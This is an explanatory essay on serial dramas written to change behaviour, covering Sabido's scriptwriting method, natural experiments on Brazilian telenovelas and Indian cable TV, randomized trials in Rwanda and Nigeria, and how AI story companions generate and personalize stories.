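# Serial drama, AI story companions and changes in people's values

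## Dramas written to change behaviour, and AI systems that tell stories

A serial drama is a long story told in regular episodes, usually on radio or television, with recurring characters. Most serials are made to attract an audience and sell advertising, but since the 1970s broadcasters, governments and charities have also used them to encourage people to join literacy classes, use contraception and get tested for HIV. Popular drama written to change what its audience knows, thinks or does is called entertainment-education, or edutainment.

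An AI story companion, a much newer form than serial drama, is an AI system that carries on a continuing story or role-play with one user and adapts it to that user. A large language model (LLM), an AI trained on text to continue text, writes the companion's words. Millions of people use such systems, but research on how the stories affect them is new, while research on serial drama goes back half a century. To judge whether the older evidence applies to AI companions, we need to know how a persuasive serial works and what changes when a model writes the next line.

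### From a sewing machine to a method

Entertainment-education on television grew out of a commercial hit, *Simplemente María* ("Simply María"), which ran in Peru for 21 months from 1969. Its producers had only wanted a profitable show. The heroine comes to Lima from the Andes, finds work as a maid, enrols in evening literacy classes, becomes pregnant and loses her job. She then learns to sew and ends up running a fashion business from Paris. According to Singhal (2007), in *Popular Media and Social Change*, about 10,000 people gathered outside the Lima church where the crew filmed María's wedding to her literacy teacher, many with gifts. In the countries that showed the serial, housemaids took up sewing, more people enrolled in literacy classes, and sales of Singer sewing machines, the make María used, rose sharply.

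Miguel Sabido, a writer, director and producer at the Mexican network Televisa, noticed the same rises in Mexico and wondered whether a serial could produce them deliberately. He turned to the psychologist Albert Bandura for a theory. In the early 1960s Bandura had shown children a film of an adult punching and kicking a plastic doll, and when the children were let into a room with the doll, they did the same. Bandura's social learning theory holds that people learn a great deal by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards, so they don't have to make every mistake themselves. Sabido reasoned that a model on a screen could teach a grandfather to sign up for a reading class in the same way that one could teach aggression.

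That is close to the plot of his first attempt, *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me"). It aired in 1975 and 1976 and ran for 280 half-hour episodes, five a week. One of its characters is an old man who cannot read his granddaughter's letters. Other people tell him he is too old to learn, but he learns anyway and reads the letters in tears.

It is harder to establish how many viewers followed him than the usual account suggests. Barker and Sabido (2005), in *Soap Operas for Social Change to Prevent HIV/AIDS*, a training guide for people who make such dramas, report that registrations for literacy classes rose from 99,000 in the year before the serial to 840,000 by its end. Singhal gives almost the same total and adds that it was double the following year's. But The Communication Initiative's *Ven Conmigo*, a short online summary, puts the increase at 63 per cent, which would mean a starting figure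 of around half a million. Even if the larger rise is right, the government was running a national literacy campaign at the time, and comparing registrations before and after the serial cannot separate its effect from the campaign's. Barker and Sabido also have a stake in the result, since Sabido invented the method and Barker works for Population Media Center, which produces dramas with it. Their guide is therefore a weak source on how well the dramas work, though it is an excellent one on how the scripts are made.

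### Building a script backwards

Sabido begins with research, whereas a dramatist normally begins with a plot and fits characters to it. Before anyone writes a scene, interviewers find out how people in the intended audience live, what they listen to, who in a family decides how many children to have, and what they would consider a fitting reward for someone who had done something very good. The team then collects the country's constitution, laws and treaty commitments into what Sabido calls a moral framework, which is meant to explain what authority a scriptwriter has to try to change how other people live. For *Acompáñame* ("Accompany Me"), his serial about family planning, Sabido asked leaders of the Catholic Church in Mexico to help.

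The values grid, which is based on the research and the framework, is a list of paired statements, for example that sending daughters to school is good and that keeping them at home is bad. Barker and Sabido insist that a drama should reinforce values the society already holds and should not create new ones. In practice, the writers look for places where everyday custom differs from official policy, and side with the policy.

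Writers then use the grid to create the cast. Positive characters live by the "good" statements and negative characters by the "bad" ones, and neither group changes. Transitional characters resemble the audience, waver between the two, and eventually adopt the "good" values. The sketches for a drama in Sudan apply this scheme to family size. Awatif, the transitional character, is 30, has six children between the ages of two and nine, is in poor health from her pregnancies and fears her husband. Her husband, Hassan, is a butcher who believes in fate and in a husband's authority. Bahia, a midwife, has three children, all at school, and her household lives fairly well on two incomes. Over the serial, Awatif moves from Hassan's views to Bahia's and ends up warning other women about the dangers of having too many children.

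The transitional character cannot change her behaviour all at once. In *Overcome the Fear (Vencer el Miedo)*, a study of a Mexican telenovela about teenage sexual health, she goes through a repeating cycle. An incident forces a choice, positive and negative characters each try to influence it, and she makes a decision that has consequences, which are bad if the decision was bad. The consequences have to result from the behaviour. A truck driver who sleeps around may catch HIV, but the writers should not kill him in a road accident, because a listener would learn nothing about sex from that.

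All this takes months. Sabido thought an audience needed some 50 episodes to form a bond with the characters, and at least 120 before lasting changes in behaviour could begin. He wanted about 70 per cent of the story to be plain entertainment and the social content confined to one of three plots, and the guide warns writers to keep all lessons out of the opening episodes. Short epilogues after the episodes comment on the characters' conduct and tell listeners where to find a clinic or a class. The team typically has about 30 episodes ready before the first broadcast and writes the rest as the serial runs, so that it can respond to what listeners say in focus groups, though the story changes slowly and in the same way for every listener.

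### Persuasion nobody planned

*Simplemente María* changed behaviour without being written to do so, and other commercial serials may have done the same on a larger scale. The best-known case is Brazil, where the network TV Globo made its telenovelas to win viewers, not as part of a family-planning campaign. Most of their heroines had one child or none, and women in areas that received Globo's signal went on to have fewer children.

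The Brazilian example includes planned messages as well as unplanned ones. By 2002, as Singhal points out, Globo was deliberately working safe sex, blood donation and care for the environment into its plots, a practice called social merchandising. After the heroine of one telenovela developed leukaemia in 2000, registrations of new bone-marrow donors rose from about 20 a month to 900. A single serial can therefore carry both planned and unplanned messages. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a pooled analysis of 77 experimental comparisons, sorts dramas by their main purpose into "education-first" and "entertainment-first". That rule is workable as long as readers remember that it describes only the makers' main aim, and that a drama may contain other messages too.

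### What a story can change

To say that a drama "changed people's values" usually runs several claims together. Family size is a good case for pulling them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person takes to be true | Children from small families stay longer at school |
| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing | Liking the idea of stopping at two |
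| Perceived norm | What a person believes others do, or believes others approve of | Most women here have five; my mother-in-law would be ashamed of me |
| Behaviour | What a person does | Visiting a clinic; having a third child |
| Value | A broad goal that guides choices across many situations | Security, tradition, achievement |

A story can change any one of these without changing the others. A listener may learn from an epilogue that the clinic is free, which changes a belief, but still want six children. She may come to want only two but have six because her husband refuses contraception. Or her preference may stay the same, but after a year of hearing about women like Bahia, she no longer thinks the neighbours would disapprove and acts on a wish she already had.

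Values are the hardest thing to infer from behaviour. Suppose Awatif had six children because she wanted security in old age, and stops having more because she now thinks two educated children would look after her better than six uneducated ones. Her behaviour has changed, and so has her belief about how to get security, but she values security as much as before. If the drama had changed the value itself, we would expect to see signs of it in matters the plot never touched, such as how she handles money or whether she would risk leaving a safe job.

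By these definitions, a values grid contains few values. The grid for the Sudanese radio drama *Ashreat Al Amal* ("Sails of Hope") includes the statements that it is good for people to understand that mosquitoes do not spread HIV, which concerns a belief, and that it is good to go for testing, which concerns a behaviour. Equal regard for sons and daughters is closer to a value. The experimental literature has a similar gap. Rahmani and colleagues sorted their findings into attitudes, beliefs, intentions, behaviours, norms and the priority people give an issue, with no separate category for values. The evidence that drama works therefore mostly concerns these other outcomes.

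### How big is an effect?

One study asks for agreement on a five-point scale, another for a score out of 100. To compare them, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), the SD being the usual spread of answers in a group. Say that people rate the idea of a two-child family from 0 to 10. In villages without the drama the average is 5.0 and the SD is 2.0, so that roughly two-thirds of people answer between 3 and 7. In villages with the drama the average is 5.5. The effect is

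(5.5 − 5.0) / 2.0 = 0.25 SD.

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average listener now gives a higher rating than about 60 per cent of the non-listeners, up from the 50 per cent expected without the drama. For comparison, Rahmani and colleagues estimate the average effect of narrative drama on attitudes at 0.276 SD, which would be a little over half a point here.

The figure is an average, so it does not show which listeners changed their views. Half a point could mean that every listener came to favour small families slightly more, or that one in ten shifted by five points and the rest did not change. The two cases call for different responses, particularly if whatever changed people's views was harmful.

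### A session with an AI story companion

Before the conversation starts, the company, the user or another user writes a character description with a name, a temperament, a history, a setting and often some sample dialogue. For example, the character might be Marta, a midwife in a port town who is blunt but fond of the user. The software puts this description at the top of a document with the company's instructions about what characters may say, followed by the conversation so far.

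The user then takes a turn, as herself or as a character she has chosen. The software adds her words to the document and gives the whole document to the LLM, which generates Marta's answer one word or part of a word at a time. Each is a likely continuation of all the text before it. The software adds the answer to the document, and the user replies. Many services also let her edit an answer, or discard it and ask for another, so she partly chooses which version of the story is kept.

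The LLM does not normally change as a result of the exchange. It can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long story the early scenes drop out. To maintain continuity between sessions, the software saves a plot summary or a list of facts about the user and inserts it in the document next time. If the user mentions that she has two children and that her husband wants a third, one saved line is enough for Marta to ask a week later how the argument ended, whereas a broadcast scriptwriter cannot follow up with individual viewers.

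The story may have no values grid, though a developer could add one in a paragraph of instructions that the user never sees. Without one, whether large families flourish or suffer in Marta's town depends on the model's training, the character description and the user's steering. Possibly nobody decides this, much as with the childless heroines at Globo.

In branching stories, an older form of interactive fiction, a writer composes every passage in advance and offers preset choices at each fork. Ten forks with two options each give 1,024 routes if none rejoin, so writers usually make them rejoin. An editor can read the whole story before release and, like Sabido, attach a consequence to each decision. In open-ended role-play, the user can type anything and the system writes the story in response, so no editor can read it first. When Character.AI, a large companion service, withdrew open-ended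 chat from under-18s in late 2025, it offered them guided stories instead. Branching stories are also easier to study, because two people who make the same choices read the same words, and an experiment can therefore test a particular story. An experiment on role-play tests a system that writes something different for each participant. Some products combine the two forms, with an LLM writing the passages and the user choosing from a menu.

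A private story, in either form, has no other listeners, and Sabido's method relies on people talking about the episode. Barker and Sabido report a survey of new family-planning clients in Ethiopia, where Population Media Center had a radio serial on the air. Almost 60 per cent had discussed the decision with a spouse, friend or neighbour before they came to the clinic, though that does not prove the serial started the conversation. In 1999 the South African television series *Soul City* showed neighbours gathering outside a violent husband's house and banging pots until he was shamed. Within weeks, Singhal writes, there were reports of people doing the same in several communities, which would be hard to do alone. Marta knows more about one woman's marriage than any broadcaster could, but none of the woman's neighbours has heard of Marta. It is therefore an open question whether a story adapted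 to one person can do what a broadcast serial did to a population.

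## Television roll-outs and birth rates

Between 1970 and 1991 Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 to 2.9. (The rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at that year's birth rates.) No government campaign caused the fall. The military rulers were keener to populate the borderlands than to limit births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same period the share of households with a television set rose from 8 to 81 per cent. But people also stayed at school longer, more women took the pill and many chose sterilisation, so we can infer very little about the effect of telenovelas from the fact that births fell while television spread.

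A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place, such as when a TV signal arrived, in place of random assignment. TV Globo reached different parts of Brazil in different years, and *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used these differences in timing to estimate how the network affected births.

### A signal that arrived in different years

Globo began broadcasting in 1965. Its signal covered only 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, but 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991. In a draft of the same paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) explain that Globo gave them the position, range and starting year of every transmitter. They used this information to work out when the signal first reached each of 3,475 areas, most about the size of a municipality.

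An example with invented numbers shows the basic comparison. In one area, 10 in every 100 women gave birth in the year before Globo arrived, and 9 in every 100 did a few years later. In another area, still without the signal, the figure fell from 11 to 10.5 over the same period. Births fell by 1.0 in the first area and 0.5 in the second, so the estimated effect of Globo is a fall of 0.5. The areas' different starting levels don't affect the result, because the calculation compares each area with its own past. Changes that were equal across the whole country also cancel out. La Ferrara and colleagues made this comparison for all the areas at once and adjusted for differences in age, marriage, schooling, wealth and religion.

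The method assumes that, without Globo, births in the two kinds of area would have moved in parallel. If the network had gone first to places where families were already shrinking, the method would wrongly attribute to television a fall that would have happened anyway. This is a concern because Globo did reach the richest and most developed regions first, but the way Brazil handed out licences makes it less serious. Under General Figueiredo, president from 1979 to 1985, the president alone decided who got one. The next government gave out a large number in the two years before Congress voted to lengthen the presidential term, many of them to companies linked to congressmen who then voted in favour. These decisions had no obvious connection with how many children people in a particular town were having.

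### Why the heroines had so few children

La Ferrara and colleagues analysed the content of 115 novelas that Globo showed at 7 pm and 8 pm, its most popular slots, between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading women aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children, 21 per cent had one, and none had more than three. In the network's first decade, all but two of the novelas had a childless heroine, so the scripts were not following the trend in real families.

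Families in the novelas were small partly for a practical reason. A novela usually follows four or five families, and the cast would become unmanageable if each had six children. Several of the writers were in trouble with the dictatorship, and at Globo they could keep arguing with it through plots about women's work, love outside marriage and the faults of machismo. They did not address family planning, but small families were part of the way of life they wanted to show.

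In a focus group that La Ferrara and colleagues describe, women from middle- and lower-class backgrounds used photographs and drawings to put together a typical television family and a typical ordinary one. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary families were poor, had more children and looked unhappy. A viewer who came to want fewer children might have been responding to the wealth as much as to the family size, and the two influences can't be separated using the birth records.

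### Which women had fewer births

Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a blog post that quotes the published article at length, reports that women in areas with Globo's signal were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a difference equal to 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a fall of about the same size.

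The 2008 draft gives a slightly larger fall of 0.6 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the average. Some copies have lost their decimal points and read "6 percentage points". That cannot be right, because the average chance of a birth was only 9.4 per cent a year, and a fall of six points would mean that Globo prevented nearly two in three births.

The breakdown by age and schooling is available only in the draft, which uses a 5 per cent sample of the 1991 census. The census did not record when each woman had given birth, so La Ferrara and colleagues inferred these dates from the ages of the children living with her. Among women under 25, whose children should all still have been at home, the method gave the right number of children in 96 per cent of cases.

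Globo had no clear effect on births among women aged 15 to 24. It lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 0.9 percentage points at ages 25 to 34, from an average of 13.5 per cent, and by 0.7 points at ages 35 to 44, from an average of 5.7 per cent. Fertility in Brazil as a whole fell in the same way, with women starting their families at the same age as before but stopping sooner. The average woman had one child by the age of 24 in both 1970 and 1991, but the average for women in their early forties fell from 6.4 children to 4.9. So viewers did not simply copy the heroines, who had no children. If young women had imitated them, we would expect first births to come later, which did not happen.

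The effect was also larger among poorer and less educated women. By the draft's estimates, the signal cut the yearly chance of a birth by about 1.4 percentage points for a woman who had never been to school. Each year of schooling reduced this effect by a little under 0.2 points, so it disappeared at seven or eight years. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that educated women already knew about other ways of living from books and the people around them.

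### How much of Brazil's decline this explains

The effect of half a percentage point recurs every year, so we can add it up over the thirty childbearing years from 15 to 44. We can then compare the sum with the fall in the total fertility rate, which dropped by 2.9 births, from 5.8 to 2.9.

| | 2008 draft | 2012 article |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of a birth | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Births per woman over 30 years | 0.18 | 0.15 |
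| Share of the fall of 2.9 | 6.2% | 5.2% |

Conversable Economist puts the share at about 7 per cent. The choice of years may explain the difference, since counting 35 years, up to the age of 49, gives 6 per cent with the published figure and 7 per cent with the draft figure.

The draft also includes a second measure, the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had ever had, which fell from 2.98 in 1970 to 2.36 in 1991. Globo's signal lowered this average by 0.03, about 5 per cent of the fall. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, although both come from the same censuses.

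These shares are a little too high in one respect, because some areas still had no signal in 1991. They may be too low in another, because the comparison leaves out any effect the novelas had on opinion in areas without the signal, through magazines, migration or gossip. Still, well over nine-tenths of the decline seems to have had other causes, and only a very large unmeasured effect would change that picture. Soap operas did shrink the Brazilian family, as is popularly claimed, but only by about a seventh of a child.

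### Was it Globo?

La Ferrara and colleagues tested the parallel-trends assumption in several ways. In the most persuasive test, they lined up all the areas by the year Globo arrived and tracked births for ten years before and after. Births began to fall only once the signal arrived, and then stayed lower. Areas where fertility had recently fallen were also no more likely to get Globo next.

They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. In one, they checked whether women already had fewer children at one census in areas that Globo would reach only by the next. They found no sign of this, but the test was weak. Its margin of error ran from about 0.03 fewer children per woman to 0.04 more, and Globo's estimated effect on that measure was 0.03 fewer, so the test could barely have detected a false effect of that size. In another, they checked whether Globo's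 presence in one area lowered births in a neighbouring area. They found no sign of this either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as Globo's estimated effect in the areas it reached.

This evidence makes it likely that the arrival of Globo lowered births, but it doesn't show that the novelas were the cause. The same signal carried news, football and advertisements, and gave people something new to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier draft that their design cannot separate the effect of the novelas from that of television in general. They offer three further pieces of evidence on that question.

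**Children's names.** In a random sample of 366 areas, La Ferrara and colleagues took the names of children in the fifth grade in 2004, most of whom were born in 1994, and checked whether any of the 20 most common belonged to a main character in that year's novelas. They found a match in 33 per cent of the areas that had Globo and in 8.5 per cent of those that did not, though the second figure represents only four of 47 areas. Scriptwriters might also pick names already fashionable in the cities, where everyone had the signal, although the researchers note that novela names tend to be unusual. The result is good evidence that parents paid attention to the stories and took something from them, but it is not evidence about how many children they wanted.

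**A rival network.** SBT, the second most popular network, started in 1981 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births, but this is weak evidence that Brazilian stories mattered rather than television alone. The fairest comparison is in areas that had SBT but not Globo, and there were very few of those. In them, SBT's estimated effect was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, not far short of Globo's, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The data are therefore compatible with SBT having had the same effect as Globo. The published article's abstract cites names and content as evidence for the novelas' influence, and does not mention SBT.

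**The content of the novelas.** Globo lowered the yearly chance of a birth by about 0.75 percentage points among women within four years of the age of a heroine in the previous year's novelas, compared with 0.45 points among other women. The effect was also roughly twice as large in years that followed a novela whose heroine rose in social status. These comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of the stories, because all the women could receive Globo and only the plots and heroines changed. Age could still confound the first comparison. Globo's effect was strongest after 25, so if most heroines were in that range, the women close to them in age could partly be those who would have responded most to anything on television. This is less of a concern because the heroines' ages varied a good deal, with only young heroines in some years and only mature ones in others.

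My reading, so to speak, of the balance is easy to state in terms of confidence.

### Divorce on the screen and off it

Only 29 per cent of the heroines were married, and 12 per cent were divorced or separated, a far higher share than among Brazilian women at the time. Chong and La Ferrara used the same roll-out to study marriage, and found that the share of separated and divorced women rose in areas that received Globo. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown impact social behaviors*, a summary of both studies, the divorce rate rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points when the leading woman in a novela was divorced or unmarried. Chong called the evidence on content "suggestive". The finding matters mainly because it concerns a second behaviour that no broadcaster had set out to change.

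### Cable television in rural India

The Brazilian census recorded births but not women's opinions, which a survey in India did record. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007; revised version published in 2009) used interviews with women in 2,700 households in Delhi and four states. Interviewers visited them in 2001, 2002 and 2003. During that time, 21 of the 180 sampled communities got cable television for the first time, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged the neighbours for a connection.

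State television was already available, but cable increased the audience and changed what people watched. In the villages that got cable in 2002, the share of people who watched television at least once a week rose from 40 to 80 per cent. One of the most popular programmes was *Kyunki Saas Bhi Kabhi Bahu Thi* (roughly, "Every Mother-in-Law Was Once a Bride"), a serial about rich industrialists in Mumbai. Women in such serials often worked outside the home, ran businesses and controlled money, and they had fewer children than women in the villages.

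After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which a husband would be justified in beating his wife. They reported more say in household decisions, and those who wanted another child were less likely to insist on a boy. More girls went to school. Fertility also fell, mainly because women waited longer between births. Three years of interviews could not show whether they would have fewer children overall. Jensen and Oster describe some of the changes as equivalent to about five years of education, even though the average village got cable only six or seven months before the next interview. They also checked for earlier trends and found that changes in attitudes between 2001 and 2002 did not predict which villages would get cable by 2003.

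Jensen and Oster acknowledge that a woman who has watched urban serials for six months may have learned what an educated interviewer would like to hear. In that case her perceived norm would have changed, but her attitude and her husband's behaviour might not have.

### The dispute over the Indian results

In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data. Using the original files and code, they reproduced most of the published results, including the one on fertility, which they did not test further. They objected to how the results were interpreted.

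The survey had not asked one of the questions as Jensen and Oster described it. The published question was whether a man may beat his wife if her family fails to provide the expected money or jewellery. A suspected dowry murder in Tamil Nadu was in the news at the time, and interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misuses household money. About 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu accepted beating in this situation, whereas only 3 per cent had accepted it in the dowry version in a separate national survey. This item contributed more than most to the overall result. When it was included, cable reduced the number of situations women found acceptable, out of six, by 0.16. Excluding it lowered the reduction to 0.11, which was only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect. The finding on women's say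 in decisions was more robust, though it too depended on which decisions they included.

They also split the sample by schooling. Cable cut the number of acceptable situations by 0.32 among women with some education, but by only 0.06 among those with none, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. In Brazil, by contrast, the least educated women responded most. Jensen and Oster had noticed in their 2007 draft that educated women responded more, but thought the pattern hard to interpret, partly because those women were also more likely to watch television. The difference in viewing can be only part of the explanation. Among women with neither schooling nor a television at home, 38 per cent watched every week in villages with cable, compared with 7 per cent in villages without it, so cable was probably reaching many women whose answers it did not change.

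The most serious objection is about statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Only 21 villages changed from having no cable to having it, and in simulations Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that a study with so few would usually miss effects of the size Jensen and Oster reported. Low power also makes the positive results less trustworthy, because a larger share of the effects detected by low-powered studies are flukes.

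The two sides exchanged replies but did not reach agreement. Jensen and Oster had a second set of data, from Tamil Nadu, on school enrolment, and they treated villages that reported no pupils in some year as missing data. Iversen and Palmer-Jones kept the zeros, added controls for school quality, and found little of the effect left. Further discussion with Jensen and Oster did not persuade them to drop the zeros. Berk Özler, who reviewed the exchange for the World Bank's Development Impact blog, objected to a different part of the reanalysis, which split an index to see which component drove the result. He argued that editors tell authors to cut this kind of exercise unless it yields an important insight. That is a fair general warning, since anyone who splits an index often enough will find a component that fails, but it is a poor defence of the beating index because one of its components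 measured something other than what readers were told.

There is still reasonable evidence that cable gave some women more say at home, but much less evidence that it made them less tolerant of violence.

### *16 and Pregnant*

The American reality series *16 and Pregnant* had no staggered roll-out that researchers could use to measure its effect on births. It aired on MTV, a youth channel, and followed pregnant teenagers through the end of pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Teenage births in the United States were already falling when it began in 2009, and the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that the series made them fall faster.

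Every part of the country got the series at the same time, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that got it early with areas that got it late. They instead compared television markets where MTV had been popular before the series began with markets where it had not, reasoning that more teenagers would see the series in the first group. But MTV's popularity depends on who lives in a place. Markets where it was popular may differ from others in income, ethnic make-up or teenagers' plans, and any of these differences could cause birth rates to follow a different trend.

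Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner's main criticism was that birth rates in the two kinds of market had not been moving in parallel before 2009, in which case the later gap would not be evidence of the series' effect. They also found that the supporting evidence from Twitter depended on how the data were weighted. In their reply, Kearney and Levine (2016) accepted that the parallel trend was the crucial issue for births. They said they would not be surprised if the Twitter estimates were sensitive to the weighting, but they did not think the finding on births depended on those estimates. They added that one can read the tweets directly, and that many amount to "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control."

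The tweets show that some viewers connected the series with their own lives and took from it roughly the lesson one would hope for. But a girl who tweets about birth control may have been going to use it anyway, and viewers who felt nothing had no reason to tweet. To estimate how many births the series prevented, we need a sound comparison between markets to tell us how many there would have been without it. The Brazilian study is more reliable here because each area had its own starting date and births did not begin to fall before it.

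### What a roll-out can and cannot isolate

These studies are especially valuable because they record what people did over years of ordinary life, without knowing that anyone was studying them. The Brazilian research also covers nearly the whole country. An experiment that shows volunteers one episode and then gives them a questionnaire has none of these advantages.

Roll-out data do not show who watched, however. The Brazilian estimates describe the effect of living within range of a transmitter, but only about 41 per cent of households had a set, on average, over the period. If only people in those households watched, the effect on women who did would be about two and a half times the effect on the area. But people also watched in neighbours' houses and public squares, and some who never watched will have heard the plot from relatives. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that cable increased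 women's say in decisions even in Indian homes without a television. The survey could not show whether those women had watched elsewhere or had picked up new ideas in conversation.

A roll-out also cannot isolate the effect of a single story, because a transmitter broadcasts the whole schedule. Comparing years with different heroines helps, but the broadcaster chose those heroines for its own reasons, so the results are only suggestive.

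Inferring a change in values from birth rates is harder still. A Brazilian woman who stopped at four children may have cared less about family than her mother did, or, like Awatif in the Sudanese drama, she may have cared just as much but changed her mind about what was good for her family. Census data would be the same in both cases. To know which story was responsible, researchers would have to choose who heard it.

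## Randomized trials of radio and television dramas

When researchers control who hears a drama, they usually randomize whole villages or neighbourhoods, because people who hear the story soon tell their neighbours about it. The comparison villages often hear a placebo, a drama on an unrelated subject, so that both groups get the same outing, company and refreshments and only the story differs. Precision depends heavily on the number of villages, so a trial with hundreds of listeners in a dozen places is less precise than one that randomizes the same number of listeners individually.

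### A serial that one region went without

The Tanzanian serial *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") came before these trials, and its evaluation was not randomized. It ran twice a week on national radio from 1993 to 1999 and promoted family planning and HIV prevention. Rogers, Vaughan and colleagues (1999) compared people in the broadcast area with people around Dodoma, where the serial did not air at first. According to The Communication Initiative, 53 per cent of people in the broadcast area had heard it at least once by 1995, and 61 per cent of those listened at least weekly, so roughly a third of people there were regular listeners.

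Between 1993 and 1995 the evaluators tracked what people considered the right age for marriage and a first birth, how many children they wanted and whether they approved of contraception. The Communication Initiative calls these "values" and links the serial to changes in them, to men's reported use of contraception and to the share of married women who were pregnant. According to its summary, Rogers and colleagues think the serial worked partly by getting people to talk to each other, and that those conversations helped to "clinch" the decision.

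The study's weakness is that it had only one comparison area. A new clinic or a bad harvest around Dodoma could have produced the same difference, and interviewing more people there would not have ruled that out. The comparison also did not last long, because by 1997 three-quarters of the people around Dodoma had heard the serial too.

### A year of *Musekeweya*

Radio played a key part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about three-quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija used radio to promote reconciliation. Its serial *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is about two communities that fall out over scarce land and government favours until one attacks the other. Censors would not have let the writers mention Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel with them was clear. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement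 for peace, while wiser characters explain how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma.

For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck sorted 12 communities into similar pairs. In each pair, she randomly assigned one community to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear *Urunana* ("Hand in Hand"), a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. She recruited 40 adults in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants visited and played them four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in total. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the comparison groups not to listen and promised them cassettes of the year's episodes afterwards. The interviews took place at the end of the year, so we don't know how long any effect lasted.

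The serial did little to persuade listeners of its explicit lessons. Both groups gave the same average answer, 3.62 on a four-point scale, when asked whether mass violence grows out of a series of small acts. *Musekeweya* listeners were slightly less likely than the other group to believe that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what the serial taught. In group discussions they also blamed "evil people" for violence more often, although the writers had tried to show that ordinary people commit it.

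Listeners' answers about how to behave did change. If someone had a 50 per cent chance of telling her children to marry within their own group, Paluck estimated that a year of *Musekeweya* would lower it to about 40 per cent. Listeners were also more likely to think that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

The researchers also observed how groups made a decision at the farewell party, when the participants thought the research was over. They gave each community a stereo and the cassettes and suggested that the group decide how to share them, while two researchers sat at the back and took notes. In the health-serial groups, somebody usually proposed giving everything to the local authority, and the rest agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, somebody usually objected, for instance by suggesting that the group elect one of its own members. Over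 the six pairs, Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions in the *Musekeweya* groups and one in the others. These numbers are very small, but the *Musekeweya* group had more dissent in four pairs and the same amount in the other two.

Paluck concluded that the serial changed perceived norms and behaviour but not personal beliefs, and people usually cite the trial that way. This conclusion depends on how she classified the questions. Several of her "norm" items, such as "It is naive to trust", were about the listener's own opinion, and the item on marriage was about the advice listeners give their own children. The only item purely about other people was whether there was mistrust in the community, and the serial had no effect on it. The "belief" items were mostly about causes and facts, and here Rwandans had bitter experience that they could weigh against the script. One participant objected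 that the killing had not built up gradually but "fell upon us like a sudden rain". It is safer to say that the serial changed people's views about how to act, and some of their conduct, but not their explanations of violence.

### *MTV Shuga* and HIV testing

Eliana La Ferrara, one of the economists behind the Brazilian study, later helped run a much larger trial in Nigeria. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, tested the third season of *MTV Shuga*, a television serial about young Africans, sex and HIV. They recruited more than 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 from audiences at free film screenings in 80 urban and semi-urban locations. They showed *Shuga* in 54 locations and *Gidi Up*, a Nigerian series with a similar setting but no educational content, in the other 26. Viewers watched eight 22-minute episodes, about three hours in total,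 in two sittings a week apart.

At least eight months later, the researchers invited everyone to a health camp and handed out vouchers for a free HIV test at a local centre, so they could count who went instead of relying on what people told them. *Shuga* raised the share who took the test by 3.1 percentage points, from about 3 to about 6 per cent. The increase in testing that people reported in interviews was 2.5 points, from a higher base of 8.6 per cent. The similar increases suggest that viewers were not just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. These figures cover everyone the researchers invited, including the quarter or so who saw neither screening, so the effect on viewers was probably a little larger.

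At the camps, the researchers also tested for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Women in the *Shuga* locations were 55 per cent less likely to have it. The estimate for men also showed a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. Chlamydia was rare in both groups, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

Condoms can't explain the fall, because viewers did not report using them more, even though *Shuga* promoted them repeatedly. Viewers also did not choose condoms more often in a game that offered either condoms or cash. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that viewers had fewer or safer partners instead, and the share of viewers without overlapping relationships rose by 3.3 percentage points. The show had modest effects on knowledge about HIV (0.13 SD) and attitudes towards people who have it (0.10 SD).

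The researchers also wanted to find out why the serial worked. A serial can change a viewer through an individual channel, in which she learns something or changes her mind regardless of who else is watching, or through a social channel, in which she changes because she thinks other people are changing. The researchers added two treatments to strengthen the social channel.

In half of the *Shuga* locations, the screening ended with video clips and graphs showing that young people elsewhere had come to share the serial's views. If viewers cared about fitting in, the clips should have most affected those who had believed that their community disagreed with *Shuga*. The clips did not affect those viewers more than others, and they had no effect on average. The second treatment offered half of the viewers tickets for up to two friends. A little under half of the viewers who received the offer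 used it. The offer made no difference to attitudes or behaviour, though viewers who brought a friend of the opposite sex learned more about HIV.

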